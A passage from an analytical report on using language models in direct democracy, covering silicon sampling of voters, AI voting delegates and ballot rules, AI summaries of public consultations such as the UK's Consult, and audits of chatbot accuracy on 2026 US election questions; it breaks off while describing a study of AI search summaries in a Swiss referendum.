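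Other surveys have produced similar results. In a Mandarin-language test, *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports 52.1% accuracy for the best language model, compared with 47% for always giving the most common answer and 58% for a conventional statistical model trained on the survey. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, found that models simulating European respondents relied on assumptions about the respondents' countries. Averaging the opinions of neighbouring countries predicted a country's opinions better than the language models did.

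### Twins built from long interviews

Most of these models had only a few facts about each person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised November 2026) gave models much more. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. Models then predicted the participants' unseen answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

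| Information or training the model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| Person's survey answers | 69.3% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuning on other participants' information and answers | 75.2% |

When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. The best model came within about four percentage points of that, which is the strongest evidence here that a digital twin can predict a person's opinions. A survey worked as well as a long interview, so citizens might not have to spend two hours talking to their delegate. However, the extra information did not improve predictions of economic choices with real rewards, so the results may not apply to every kind of decision. The study did not test votes on ballot measures.

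The interviews and surveys also reduced but did not remove other distortions. Models that know only demographics tend to simulate people who are too alike and whose opinions fit an ideology too neatly. In the Chilean test, for example, the simulated people had at most 6.2% of the variation found among real participants on a map of their preferences. Given both the interview and the survey, Park and colleagues' model closed about half of the gap on a typical measure of distortion.

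The remaining gap matters for direct democracy because voters can have unusual combinations of opinions. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) looked for such people among simulated respondents. They had models answer 100 questions from each of two US surveys, using demographic descriptions and up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. They then found the simulated person most similar to each real one and focused on the real people with the poorest matches. They scored these matches so that 1 means they were as close as matches between real people, and a higher score means they were worse.

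On the 2024 election survey, six models scored between 1.28 and 1.37, where lower is better. A method that drew each answer at random from the real totals, ignoring how one person's answers relate to each other, scored 1.25. Stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, narrowed or closed the gap, but none matched a statistical model that also used the links between pairs of questions, which scored 1.09. The statistical methods had an advantage because they used the real respondents' answers. Still, the result is a problem for Hidalgo, who wants delegates to free voters from party programmes. A voter whose opinions fit no party would gain most from a personal delegate, but may be the hardest to predict without detailed information about her.

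### Why average accuracy is not enough

A slight bias that many agents share can reverse a result, and a high average accuracy doesn't rule this out. Suppose again that 52% of citizens support a measure and agents vote for everyone. The agents' votes in favour come from supporters whom they predict correctly and opponents whom they predict wrongly:

predicted support = supporters × accuracy for supporters + opponents × (1 − accuracy for opponents)

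If the agents are right about 77% of people on each side, the share of yes votes is 0.52 × 0.77 + 0.48 × 0.23, or 51.1%, and the measure passes. The table compares this result with the result for agents that are better at predicting opponents.

| Accuracy for supporters | Accuracy for opponents | Average accuracy | Predicted support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 77% | 77% | 51.1% | Passes |
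| 70% | 84% | 76.7% | 44.1% | Fails |

In a large electorate, agents that do better than chance preserve the majority if they are equally accurate for supporters and opponents. But with average accuracy still at about 77%, this measure would fail if the agents were just over two percentage points less accurate for supporters than for opponents.

Such gaps occurred in Brazil, where predictions were better for liberals. Models' errors can also lean in one direction. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared models' estimates with polls before the 2024 US presidential election, and found that the models consistently overestimated how favourably people viewed Kamala Harris. Their errors about Donald Trump went both ways. Gemini's advice to German voters may have had a similar problem. Atkinson and Saproza report that only 15% of their sample said they had voted for the AfD, while Gemini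 recommended it to about twice that share. But Gemini was matching opinions to parties rather than predicting votes, and some people may not have wanted to admit voting for the AfD.

A statistician who knew the accuracy for each side could correct the total. In the second row of the table, subtracting the 16% error rate for opponents from the predicted support leaves 28.1%, and dividing this by 0.54 (0.70 + 0.84 − 1) gives the true 52%. But officials could learn the two accuracies for a new measure only by asking a sample of citizens how they would vote on it, and that sample would itself provide an estimate of the result. The corrected total would also no longer be a count of the agents' votes.

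A model can estimate public opinion without simulating each citizen. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that asking a model directly how a group's opinions are distributed generally gave better predictions than simulating the group's members one by one.

### Swiss referendums

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* tested leading models on 48 Swiss federal votes from 2021 to 2026, with a yes or no answer for each. The models gave their own answers rather than predicting how individual citizens would vote. GPT-5.4's answers matched the national result in 97.9% of cases. Grok 4.20, which answered no to 45 of the 48 proposals, matched it in 60.4%.

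The models may also have remembered some results from their training data. For two models, the study could compare earlier votes with eight held after their release. The match fell from 80% to 75% for one and from 75% to 62.5% for the other, but eight votes are too few to tell whether the models were partly relying on memory.

When the winning side received 55% of the vote or less, four of the eight models with usable answers matched the result at most 54% of the time. Eight of the 48 votes had a margin under three percentage points, narrower than in the example above. The language of the question could also matter. Mistral's model voted yes on 17% of the proposals when asked in German and on 38% when asked in Italian. If agents behaved the same way, they could vote differently for two citizens with identical views because the citizens spoke different languages.

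### Voting rules and absent voters

Some voting rules withstand prediction errors better than others. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters, using data from three US national elections and from City Idea, a 2023 vote in the Swiss town of Aarau on how to spend part of the public budget. They compared the AI models' ballots with the real voters' ballots. The match was 84.5% in the US elections, which offered two options, but only 5.7% on the actual Aarau ballots and 28% on practice ballots from a survey. These figures are not comparable with the accuracies in Brazil, because the measure compares how two ballots order each pair of options, but they show that the models struggled with long lists of projects.

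The town could count such ballots in several ways. The simplest, which researchers call the greedy method, is to fund projects in order of votes until the money runs out. The method of equal shares instead gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can pay only for projects that voter supports.

Suppose 100 residents have 100,000 francs to spend, and two large projects cost 60,000 each and have 51 and 49 supporters. The greedy method funds the first, but if agents wrongly switch two votes from the first to the second, the 60,000 francs go to the second instead. Under equal shares, each resident controls 1,000 francs, so neither group can afford its project. The 25 supporters of a 20,000-franc playground can fund it. If the agents overlook four of them, the other 21 can still pay for it, provided they have not spent their money on something else.

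In the simulations, the winning projects under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method, matched the winners from the human ballots 69.9% of the time on average. This rate was 31.6% higher than under the greedy method. Equal shares usually funds more projects, which makes a match more likely, but its advantage was still 22.8% when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

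Proportional rules could make AI voting safer when a town chooses among many small projects, but they would not help with the 52% measure, because a yes-or-no referendum involves one decision and no budget to divide.

Majumdar and colleagues also tested when AI votes for absent citizens bring the result closer to that of full turnout. They removed the ballots of people in Aarau whose survey answers suggested they were likely to abstain because of little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions. AI models then voted for some of them. In the best case, 94 AI votes for 126 people with little political interest restored up to 50% more of the lost match with the full-turnout result than AI votes for people chosen at random. When absentees differ from other voters, particular projects lose support, so AI votes can restore more.

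But these "absent" citizens had voted and answered surveys. People who don't vote may have different opinions, and there would probably be less information about them. The models relied on such information, and their match with human ballots fell most, by 18.1%, when the researchers withheld what people had said about the kinds of project they preferred. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were also no longer new when a journal published *Generative AI voting* in February 2026.

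The researchers do not recommend that AI replace voters who choose to abstain. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) adds that people may have good reasons to abstain and that abstaining can send a powerful message. If someone abstains because she thinks a referendum is a sham, an agent that votes for her misrepresents her whichever side it chooses.

### Opinions that people have not formed yet

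An agent can only match a view that its owner has. Many voters have no view on a ballot measure until the campaign, and some have little basis for one even when they vote. According to *Explainable AI for Smart Decision-Making in Swiss Referendums (smartinfo)*, a project description from the Bern University of Applied Sciences, a significant number of Swiss citizens cannot give a reason for their vote related to the proposal's content. If a voter has never thought about a measure, an agent can only substitute what similar people think or what her other opinions seem to imply. She might accept the result as her own view, or she might have reached a different one if she had read the arguments.

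What voters read during a campaign can change how they vote. Research led by the political scientist Oliver Strijbis, described in Swissinfo's *Content of voting booklet found to often decide Swiss votes*, found that the content of the official booklet shifts voting by more than 15 percentage points, with the largest effect among voters in the political centre. An agent could read the booklet too, but it would have to predict how its owner would respond to arguments she has not heard, which is harder than predicting what she thinks now.

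Discussion can also change opinions. In the UK assembly that used the Habermas Machine, support for easier entry for asylum seekers grew from a minority to a narrow majority, so a vote by agents that perfectly predicted every member's starting opinion would have rejected it.

A prediction may also influence the opinion it is supposed to predict. In an experiment described in *The role of vote advice application in direct-democratic opinion formation*, researchers randomly assigned some Swiss voters to use a voting advice application a week before a referendum. Users were less likely than other voters to be undecided, and the advice could change people's voting intentions or strengthen existing ones. If a citizen agrees with her AI delegate's recommendation after seeing it, that doesn't prove the delegate predicted her view correctly. To test the prediction, researchers would have to record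 her view before she sees the recommendation.

A planned project at ETH Zurich could provide a better test. The NOMIS Foundation's *Trustworthy AI Voting Assistants and Supported Democracy* describes "voting twice", in which an AI system makes a non-binding recommendation and the citizen then casts the vote that counts. If the system also made recommendations for a second group but hid them until after the vote, researchers could see how often it was wrong, which side its mistakes favoured, and how many people in the first group it had persuaded.

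## Do AI summaries and consensus statements keep what people said?

A model that combines people's written opinions can misreport them, even though it doesn't have to predict what people think. Suppose a town asks residents whether to close its high street to cars, and a model summarises 400 replies. The invented examples below show four ways the summary could fail.

| Failure | Replies | Summary |
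|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Nobody mentions air pollution | "Residents are worried about air pollution." |
| Shifted meaning | "I'd accept the closure if the buses ran later." | "Residents support the closure." |
| Lost minority point | Three wheelchair users couldn't reach the pharmacy | No mention of access |
| Vague wording | Half want the street closed, half want it open | "Residents want a street that works for everyone." |

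A careful reader could catch invented content or shifted meaning by comparing each sentence of the summary with the replies. Omitted points and vague wording are harder to catch, because every sentence in the summary may still be true.

### Why automatic scores can miss a "not"

Developers often score summaries automatically because human checks are slow. One common family of scores, ROUGE, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. In its simplest form:

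score = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

If the reference is the nine-word sentence "Most residents do not want the high street closed", a model that drops "not" reverses the meaning but still scores 16 ÷ 17, or 94%. All eight of its words are in the reference, and the missing "not" counts no more than any other word. A model that writes "The majority of people would keep the high street open" gets the meaning right but scores 6 ÷ 19, or 32%, because it shares only three words with the reference.

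Developers can also ask another LLM to judge the summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared LLM judges' ratings with people's. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five models summarise them. In 4,500 further responses, people wrote their own opinion on a question and then rated a summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion. The correlation between LLM judges' ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match. A small model the researchers trained on the human ratings reached about 0.48. Each rating came from only one person, so some of the mismatch is probably ordinary variation between people.

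### Minority opinions in summaries of large deliberations

The researchers then used their trained judge to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of two questions, they collected 1,000 new opinions and asked respondents whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented those who said yes less well than it represented the other respondents. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. By comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst models were only 0.07 apart.

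The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as one that welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race. Most models represented these less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. For randomly chosen groups, the difference was at most 0.002. The judge is imperfect, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain, but they consistently disadvantaged minorities.

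Of the people who felt alone in their view or made a rare argument, fewer than one in ten did both. Some who felt alone had written something quite common, such as that they needed more data before judging tariffs. People with rare arguments often didn't know their arguments were rare. An organiser who asks participants whether they feel left out would therefore miss many of the lost points.

A point that few people raise may be the most important one. Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulations*, compared an AI-drafted transport rule with the one the US government adopted. The AI's policy recommendations seemed to depend too much on how many commenters took each side and too little on their evidence. Its summaries of the comments were more promising.

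Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The researchers treat this as a limitation, but they scored each summary against the opinions that went into it, so a level score also means that a summary of 300 opinions represented people about as well as a summary of 100. The amount of text a model could read at once was a serious constraint when *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) described early trials with Anthropic's Claude. Newer models can read far more, but a test with 1,000 opinions is still much smaller than a free-form ballot with millions.

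### The UK's Consult

The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and an LLM then assigns themes to each response. Officials still draw the conclusions. The main risks are that Consult misses a point in a response or attributes a point to someone who didn't make it.

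The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the Consult tool on a consultation about health and disability benefits. It had 125 people review Consult's themes for 87,738 responses to 17 questions. In the main round, one reviewer checked each of 70,738 responses and left the themes unchanged for 73%. In a separate round, two reviewers checked each of the other 17,000 responses and chose identical themes for 65%.

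The evaluation also gives partial credit through a measure called F1. If a reviewer assigns themes A and C and Consult assigns only A, Consult has found half of the right themes (½), and all of the themes it assigned were right (1). F1 combines these two numbers into a score of ⅔. Consult's average F1 against a single reviewer was 0.816, higher than the average of 0.710 between two reviewers.

The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process, but the comparison favours Consult because reviewers saw its themes before choosing their own. If two reviewers each corrected a quarter of Consult's answers, but never on the same responses, each would agree with Consult 75% of the time and with the other reviewer only 50% of the time, even if every correction were right. In a fairer test, people would label the responses without seeing Consult's answers. Reviewers may also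 have accepted some themes too readily, since the median check took 19 seconds.

Reviewers correcting Consult's work added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult missed a point about three times as often as it credited someone with one they hadn't made. In 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200, reviewers found a point that was not on the list of themes. They corrected responses from disabled and non-disabled people at almost the same rate.

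These mistakes moved common themes by only half a place in the ranking on average. But the ranking left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. The test therefore can't show whether Consult reliably counts rare problems, which are the main reason for reading every free-form ballot.

Consult did less well at first on responses sent through a campaign website. Its F1 scores were about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored only 0.48 against each other. In a second round, with one reviewer per response, Consult scored about 0.86. The size of this jump suggests that the score depends heavily on who checks the themes and how.

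The Scottish Government used the AI tool Consult on more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures, according to Healthcare Management's *Government-built AI tool reviews consultation responses for first time*. The UK government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that reviewers in this consultation left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and that the F1 score was 0.76.

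### Four models, four sets of themes

US agencies are developing similar tools for public comments on proposed rules, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of model matters. They ran four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,260 comments about a rule on what shops must stock to take part in SNAP, the US food assistance programme.

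All four models were good at telling supporters from opponents. On 150 comments that the researchers had classified themselves, their average accuracy ranged from 93% to 96%. But they described people's arguments very differently. GPT-5.4 found 237 themes on average, and Mistral's model found 137. The researchers measured the overlap between two lists of themes as the number on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 0.13 when the same model received differently worded instructions, and 0.03 between different models.

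Some of the difference is in wording, since "cost burden" and "economic impact" count as separate themes. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini also put fewer of the comments into a few large themes than the other two models did. An official could get a different impression of the public's concerns from each model, even if all four were equally accurate at identifying support and opposition.

With a fixed list of 17 categories, written by nutrition researchers, the deepest disagreements between the models disappeared. Najera and colleagues argue that the list only concealed them, because each comment had to go into one category even if it made several arguments. They suggest running several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. In a trial with 40 comments, a human annotator who reviewed the models' labels often came up with an interpretation that none of the models had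 produced. This approach would still miss a comment that every model misread in the same way.

### Bowling Green and Engaged California

In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, posted 3,940 ideas for the area's next 25 years on Polis and voted on them more than a million times, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, supplied an AI tool called Sensemaker to summarise the results. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* reports that 90% of surveyed local leaders said they understood the community's wishes better. This figure measures satisfaction, but leaders who had not read the ideas themselves couldn't know what the summary had left out.

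Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* says that the developers checked Sensemaker's output for invented content, by hand and automatically, but gives no error rate. It does report that Sensemaker puts a statement under the same topics about 90% of the time when it is rerun, though the tool could be choosing the same wrong topics each time.

Sensemaker helps prevent invented agreement by using vote counts to choose the statements for its sections on common ground and disagreement. Those sections link to the original statements. They leave out statements with fewer than 20 votes, which prevents two people's approval from being presented as broad support but also excludes ideas that few people saw. The overview at the top summarizes other summaries and doesn't draw on these sections, so a busy reader may see only the part furthest from what residents wrote.

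Engaged California, a state programme, asked government employees how to make their work more efficient. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes how the team analysed 2,477 comments from 1,469 people. The team first wanted to rank the most popular solutions. The AI extracted problems and solutions from each comment, but the team couldn't reliably match and count them because the comments contained so much context. It sorted the comments into 10 themes and 65 subthemes instead. This was probably a good decision, because a ranking based on poor matches would have looked more precise than it was.

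Researchers built the categories from a random sample of comments they had sorted by hand, the AI labelled the rest, and engineers compared its labels with the researchers'. When the AI couldn't place a comment, it sometimes applied all 65 subthemes. The team improved the instructions and labelled the remaining odd cases by hand. Its account doesn't include an error rate, but Government Technology reports that the programme's raw data is open to independent analysis, so outsiders could calculate one.

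### The Swiss party experiment

A party's official text is also a kind of consensus statement, because it presents one position for members who may disagree. In the second chapter of his 2026 thesis, Gudiño-Rosero tested whether AI could represent more of the members' views than party press releases do. The experiment covered 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties and 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026.

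1. Software organised each lawmaker's votes, speeches and related party documents from 2003 to 2023 by topic. An AI agent used this record to write the lawmaker's position on each proposal, and had to follow the lawmaker's actual vote in parliament.
2. Another model wrote four short draft statements for the party. The agents rated how well each draft represented them, and the model used their criticisms of the best one to write four more, for five rounds.
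3. Software divided the party's lawmakers into factions according to their voting records. A statement covered a faction if the faction's agents gave it an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5.
4. The same agents rated the party's press release.

A statement that covers two of four factions has a coverage of 50%, however small those factions are. The table shows how often the AI statements clearly had higher coverage than the press release. The ratings in the last column came from a model that read the lawmakers' speeches on the proposal instead of their earlier records.

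| Party | Ratings from earlier records | Ratings from speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

The AI statements did better in most cases, but no lawmaker rated any of them. How well the agents' ratings of press releases matched the speeches also varied by party, with a correlation of 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.25 for The Centre and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. The Centre's nine wins out of ten are therefore weaker evidence than they look. Press releases also have a different purpose. A party may want to persuade voters and appear united, so a release that leaves out an internal dispute may still do what the party intended.

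### Does agreement on a text settle anything?

In a press release opposing a proposed climate fund, the Centre party put the cost at up to 9.5 billion francs a year. The AI statement included more objections, such as the pressure on cantons, but gave no figures. Hardly anyone on either side would oppose its call for "targeted, efficient, transparent, and legally accountable measures". Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that high coverage can hide disagreement. Every faction may find its concern in the text without voters learning that the party is divided.

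The same objection applies to consensus statements written for citizens. Low and Duys compare Habermolt's ranking to a popularity contest that produces "bland statements nobody objects to". High ratings, such as those for the abortion statements, don't refute this objection, because people can endorse a statement that commits them to nothing or that each side reads differently.

A vague statement may still be accurate. If residents agree only that rents are too high, a summary that adds a remedy misreports them. Agreement on a broad aim can also help, because it rules out some options and shows officials where to look for a compromise. Developers can also ask a model for more than a bland text. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that a party's AI should state its recommendation plainly and then list the points on which the party's lawmakers disagree.

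This is a good defence of a statement that only describes opinion. It is weaker if a government presents the statement as a settlement, because somebody then has to decide what the vague words require. Researchers could test for this by asking opposed groups, separately, what the text commits them to. Suppose 85% of tenants and 85% of landlords endorse the statement "Rents should be fair to tenants and let landlords maintain their buildings." The answers might look like this:

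| Does the statement require this? | Tenants who say yes | Landlords who say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs within a month | 85% | 80% |
| A limit on yearly rent increases | 80% | 15% |

In this invented example, the two groups have agreed about repairs but not about rents. The researchers should run the same test on a detailed proposal, since people also disagree about what precise laws mean. If the gap between the groups is just as wide there, vague wording isn't the cause. The studies of the Habermas Machine and the abortion statements measured how much people agreed with a text or how well it captured their view, not whether they interpreted it the same way.

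### Comparison with human summarisers

People make these mistakes too. Consult's reviewers chose different themes for about a third of the responses, even though they started from the same suggestions. Lazar and Manuali point out that officials' own summaries of consultations probably have gaps and biases too. A fair test would therefore compare AI summaries with those of a tired official or a contractor, who may have read thousands of responses that month.

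If a resident's point is missing from a report, she can ask the official who wrote it why, and the official can check the notes, admit a mistake and correct the report. A model's explanation of why it left a point out is less reliable. The official's advantage is smaller in a very large consultation, where she is unlikely to remember any particular response.

Good records can make up for some of this. In the Engaged California exercise, officials could trace recommendations to specific comments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The California team also keeps the instructions it gave the AI and the versions of the models it used. Low and Duys suggest borrowing from a research method in which every claim about what participants believe must rest on quotes from them.

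Links to quotes help readers find invented content and changed meanings. They don't reveal points the summary left out, because they lead only to the comments it used. To find those points, a checker has to read from the full set of comments. A random sample of 200 comments has an 87% chance of including a point that one person in 100 made, but only an 18% chance of including one that one person in 1,000 made. For a 95% chance of including the rarer point, the checker would have to read about 3,000 comments, which would take about 16 hours at 19 seconds each.

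Organisers could also show each participant where her comment ended up in the summary and ask whether the summary represents it correctly. She would have only one comment to check, and she knows what she meant. Few of Habermolt's users corrected their agents, so most participants might ignore the request. But if one in ten of 20,000 participants replied, the organisers would have 2,000 checks, many probably from people who suspected a mistake.

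## Do chatbots leave voters better informed?

Tools such as Consult condense what citizens tell officials. Voters can likewise use chatbots to condense official guides, news and campaign material into an answer they have time to read. Lazar and Manuali point out that voters can check the answer against another source, but first have to suspect that it might be wrong.

### Who asked chatbots about the 2026 midterms

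*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people. About half of US adults use chatbots, but in mid-October only 8% were deliberately asking them about the elections of 3 November 2026. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) lists what the 427 respondents who did so wanted to know.

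| Purpose | Share of these users |
|---|---|
| Candidates' positions on issues | 76% |
| Checking something they had heard or read | 71% |
| Candidates' lives and careers | 65% |
| Suggestions on how to choose a candidate | 40% |
| Registration, polling places or postal voting | 40% |

So only about 3% of all adults asked for help with choosing. Hall and his colleagues' estimate is far higher, at one in five Americans, but it covers anyone who asks ChatGPT for political advice, which need not concern a particular election. People may also be wary of asking for help with choosing. In Verasight's April poll, *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of adults were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

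Many more people see AI answers without asking for them. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew finding that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries above their search results.

Voters who ask chatbots for help may need it most with minor races and other items at the bottom of the ballot. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Other voters told NPR that they used chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. Ballot measures often get little coverage too.

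### Four audits of election answers

The most detailed of the 2026 audits is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism. In June, ISD asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen were ordinary questions about matters such as registration, identification and postal voting, and the other five contained false or misleading claims.

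The chatbots' answers to ordinary questions in English were accurate and complete in 71% of cases, incomplete or unclear in 16%, outdated in 6% and inaccurate in 6%. Meta's model, Muse Spark, twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November.

ISD estimates that 12% of the answers, the outdated and inaccurate ones, could seriously mislead a voter. That may be too low because it excludes incomplete answers. By ISD's definition, an incomplete answer may leave out a step that voters need to take, and officials might reject their ballots or turn them away if they skip it.

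States United, a non-profit organisation, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search in two rounds and found that factual errors fell to zero by the second. Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, got much worse results from the four it tested. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, by one of Forum AI's experts, explains that citing a foreign state-controlled outlet could be enough for an answer to count as flawed.

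A study for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) found that in October, 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported on the study the day before the election, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results.

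| Audit | Systems and size | Graders | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISD, by de la Fuente and colleagues | Six models, 900 ordinary answers in English | Seven analysts, after a first check by an LLM | Wrong, outdated, unclear or incomplete | 29% |
| States United, autumn 2025 | ChatGPT and Google AI, 497 answers | States United, using official state sources | A factual error | 8.2% and 6.9% |
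| States United, early 2026 | ChatGPT and Google AI, 402 answers | States United, using official state sources | A factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg Law | Four chatbots, over 3,100 questions on all news topics | Forum AI's experts | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% of election answers |
| IFPG, reported by Bot Mutiny | Seven chatbots and AI search tools | The consultancy Dewey Square Group | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |

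### Why the error rates differ

Much of the difference comes from how the graders treated omissions. A chatbot might give a voter the right address and deadline for returning a postal ballot but not mention that she must sign the envelope. States United would have found no error, since every statement is true, but ISD's analysts would have marked the answer incomplete. States United warns that accurate answers often left out what voters needed. When it asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, 88.9% of the answers omitted at least one candidate.

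States United's zero is also partly due to a change in Google's answers. Partway through the second round, Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links, which contains hardly any claims that could be wrong. All 79 responses that States United collected through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing took this form. The second round also covered three states instead of six, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks.

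ISD, by contrast, picked states where mistakes were likely, partly because their rules had recently changed or were the subject of lawsuits. Its average also combines models that performed very differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary questions in English, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Testing only the two best models would have produced a failure rate of about 13%.

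Forum AI asked about news as well as procedures, and it counted an answer as wrong if it contained a single factual error. Longer answers are more likely to fail this standard. If 98% of a chatbot's claims are correct and its mistakes are independent of each other, an answer with three claims has a 6% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance. A chatbot can therefore fail often even if few of its claims are false, although a single false claim about a deadline is enough to prevent someone from voting.

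Most audits also use a blank account for each question, whereas voters have chat histories and ask follow-up questions. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies these differences. The researchers told her it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

The audits agree more closely on which chatbots to use. In the IFPG study, ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated answers to about one voting question in ten, and Anthropic's Claude to one in three. OpenAI's model also did much better than Anthropic's in ISD's test. Both companies disputed parts of the findings that NPR reported in November. Chatbots have generally improved since early 2024, when testers in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of the answers inaccurate and one model wrongly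 answered that Californians could vote by text message. But a voter may still use a chatbot that does badly on these questions without knowing it.

### False stories and foreign propaganda

Chatbots were better at rejecting false stories than at explaining the rules. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (July 2026) examined 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, with help from NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

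NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, counting a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above the results failed more often. The ISD audit similarly found that no model endorsed misleading claims about domestic matters such as voting machines and non-citizen voters more than 4% of the time, though Muse Spark hedged in 22% of its answers.

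A well-known false story is in one respect an easier test for a chatbot than a county's rules for postal ballots, because fact-checkers have often written about the story already and a chatbot with web access can find their articles. Morgan Wack, a researcher in Zurich, found in a working paper cited by NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. The risk of inaccurate answers should therefore be fairly low for a national initiative that newspapers cover for months, and higher for a city measure when almost everything online about it comes from the two campaigns.

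### Facts about voting and explanations of a measure

Most of the questions in these audits were about how to vote or who was standing. Voters need to know how to vote in any election, but in a referendum they also need to know what the measure would change, who would pay for it and what each side expects to happen. They need these explanations more than voters in candidate elections do, because the ballot has no party labels to guide them.

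Questions about ballot measures are harder to grade than questions about voting procedures. A question about a registration deadline has one right answer, which is on an official website. For Proposition 4 in California in 2024, a chatbot could have correctly reported either the official estimate of the repayments or the opponents' higher figure, and a voter who read only one would have got a different impression from a voter who read only the other. For Proposition 34, a chatbot could have accurately described the rules on prescription drug revenues but left out the organisation that opponents said the rules targeted.

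ISD's researchers listed everything a complete answer should contain before they graded the models, and this method could be adapted to ballot measures. Each campaign could submit five facts that it thinks voters need, and a neutral panel could remove any that are false. If a chatbot's answer then included four of the yes side's facts and one of the no side's, the score would show a slant even if every sentence was true. The campaigns would argue about the list, but voters could at least read it.

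### Google's AI summaries and the Swiss population vote

*Restricted (Over)view*, by Hertweck, describes a study of AI summaries during Switzerland's 2026 referendum campaign on capping the population at ten million. From mid-April until the vote on 14 June, AlgorithmWatch CH, a campaign and research organisation, and the University of Zurich used software to run 456 different queries on Google and Bing in five languages. The queries included "how to vote?" and the names that each campaign used for the initiative. The software made 192,976 searches and collected 47,728 AI summaries.

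Google showed a summary for about half of the queries. Bing showed one for around 80% in the first days and then almost never, possibly because it had detected the automated searches. The comparison therefore mainly uses the early data.

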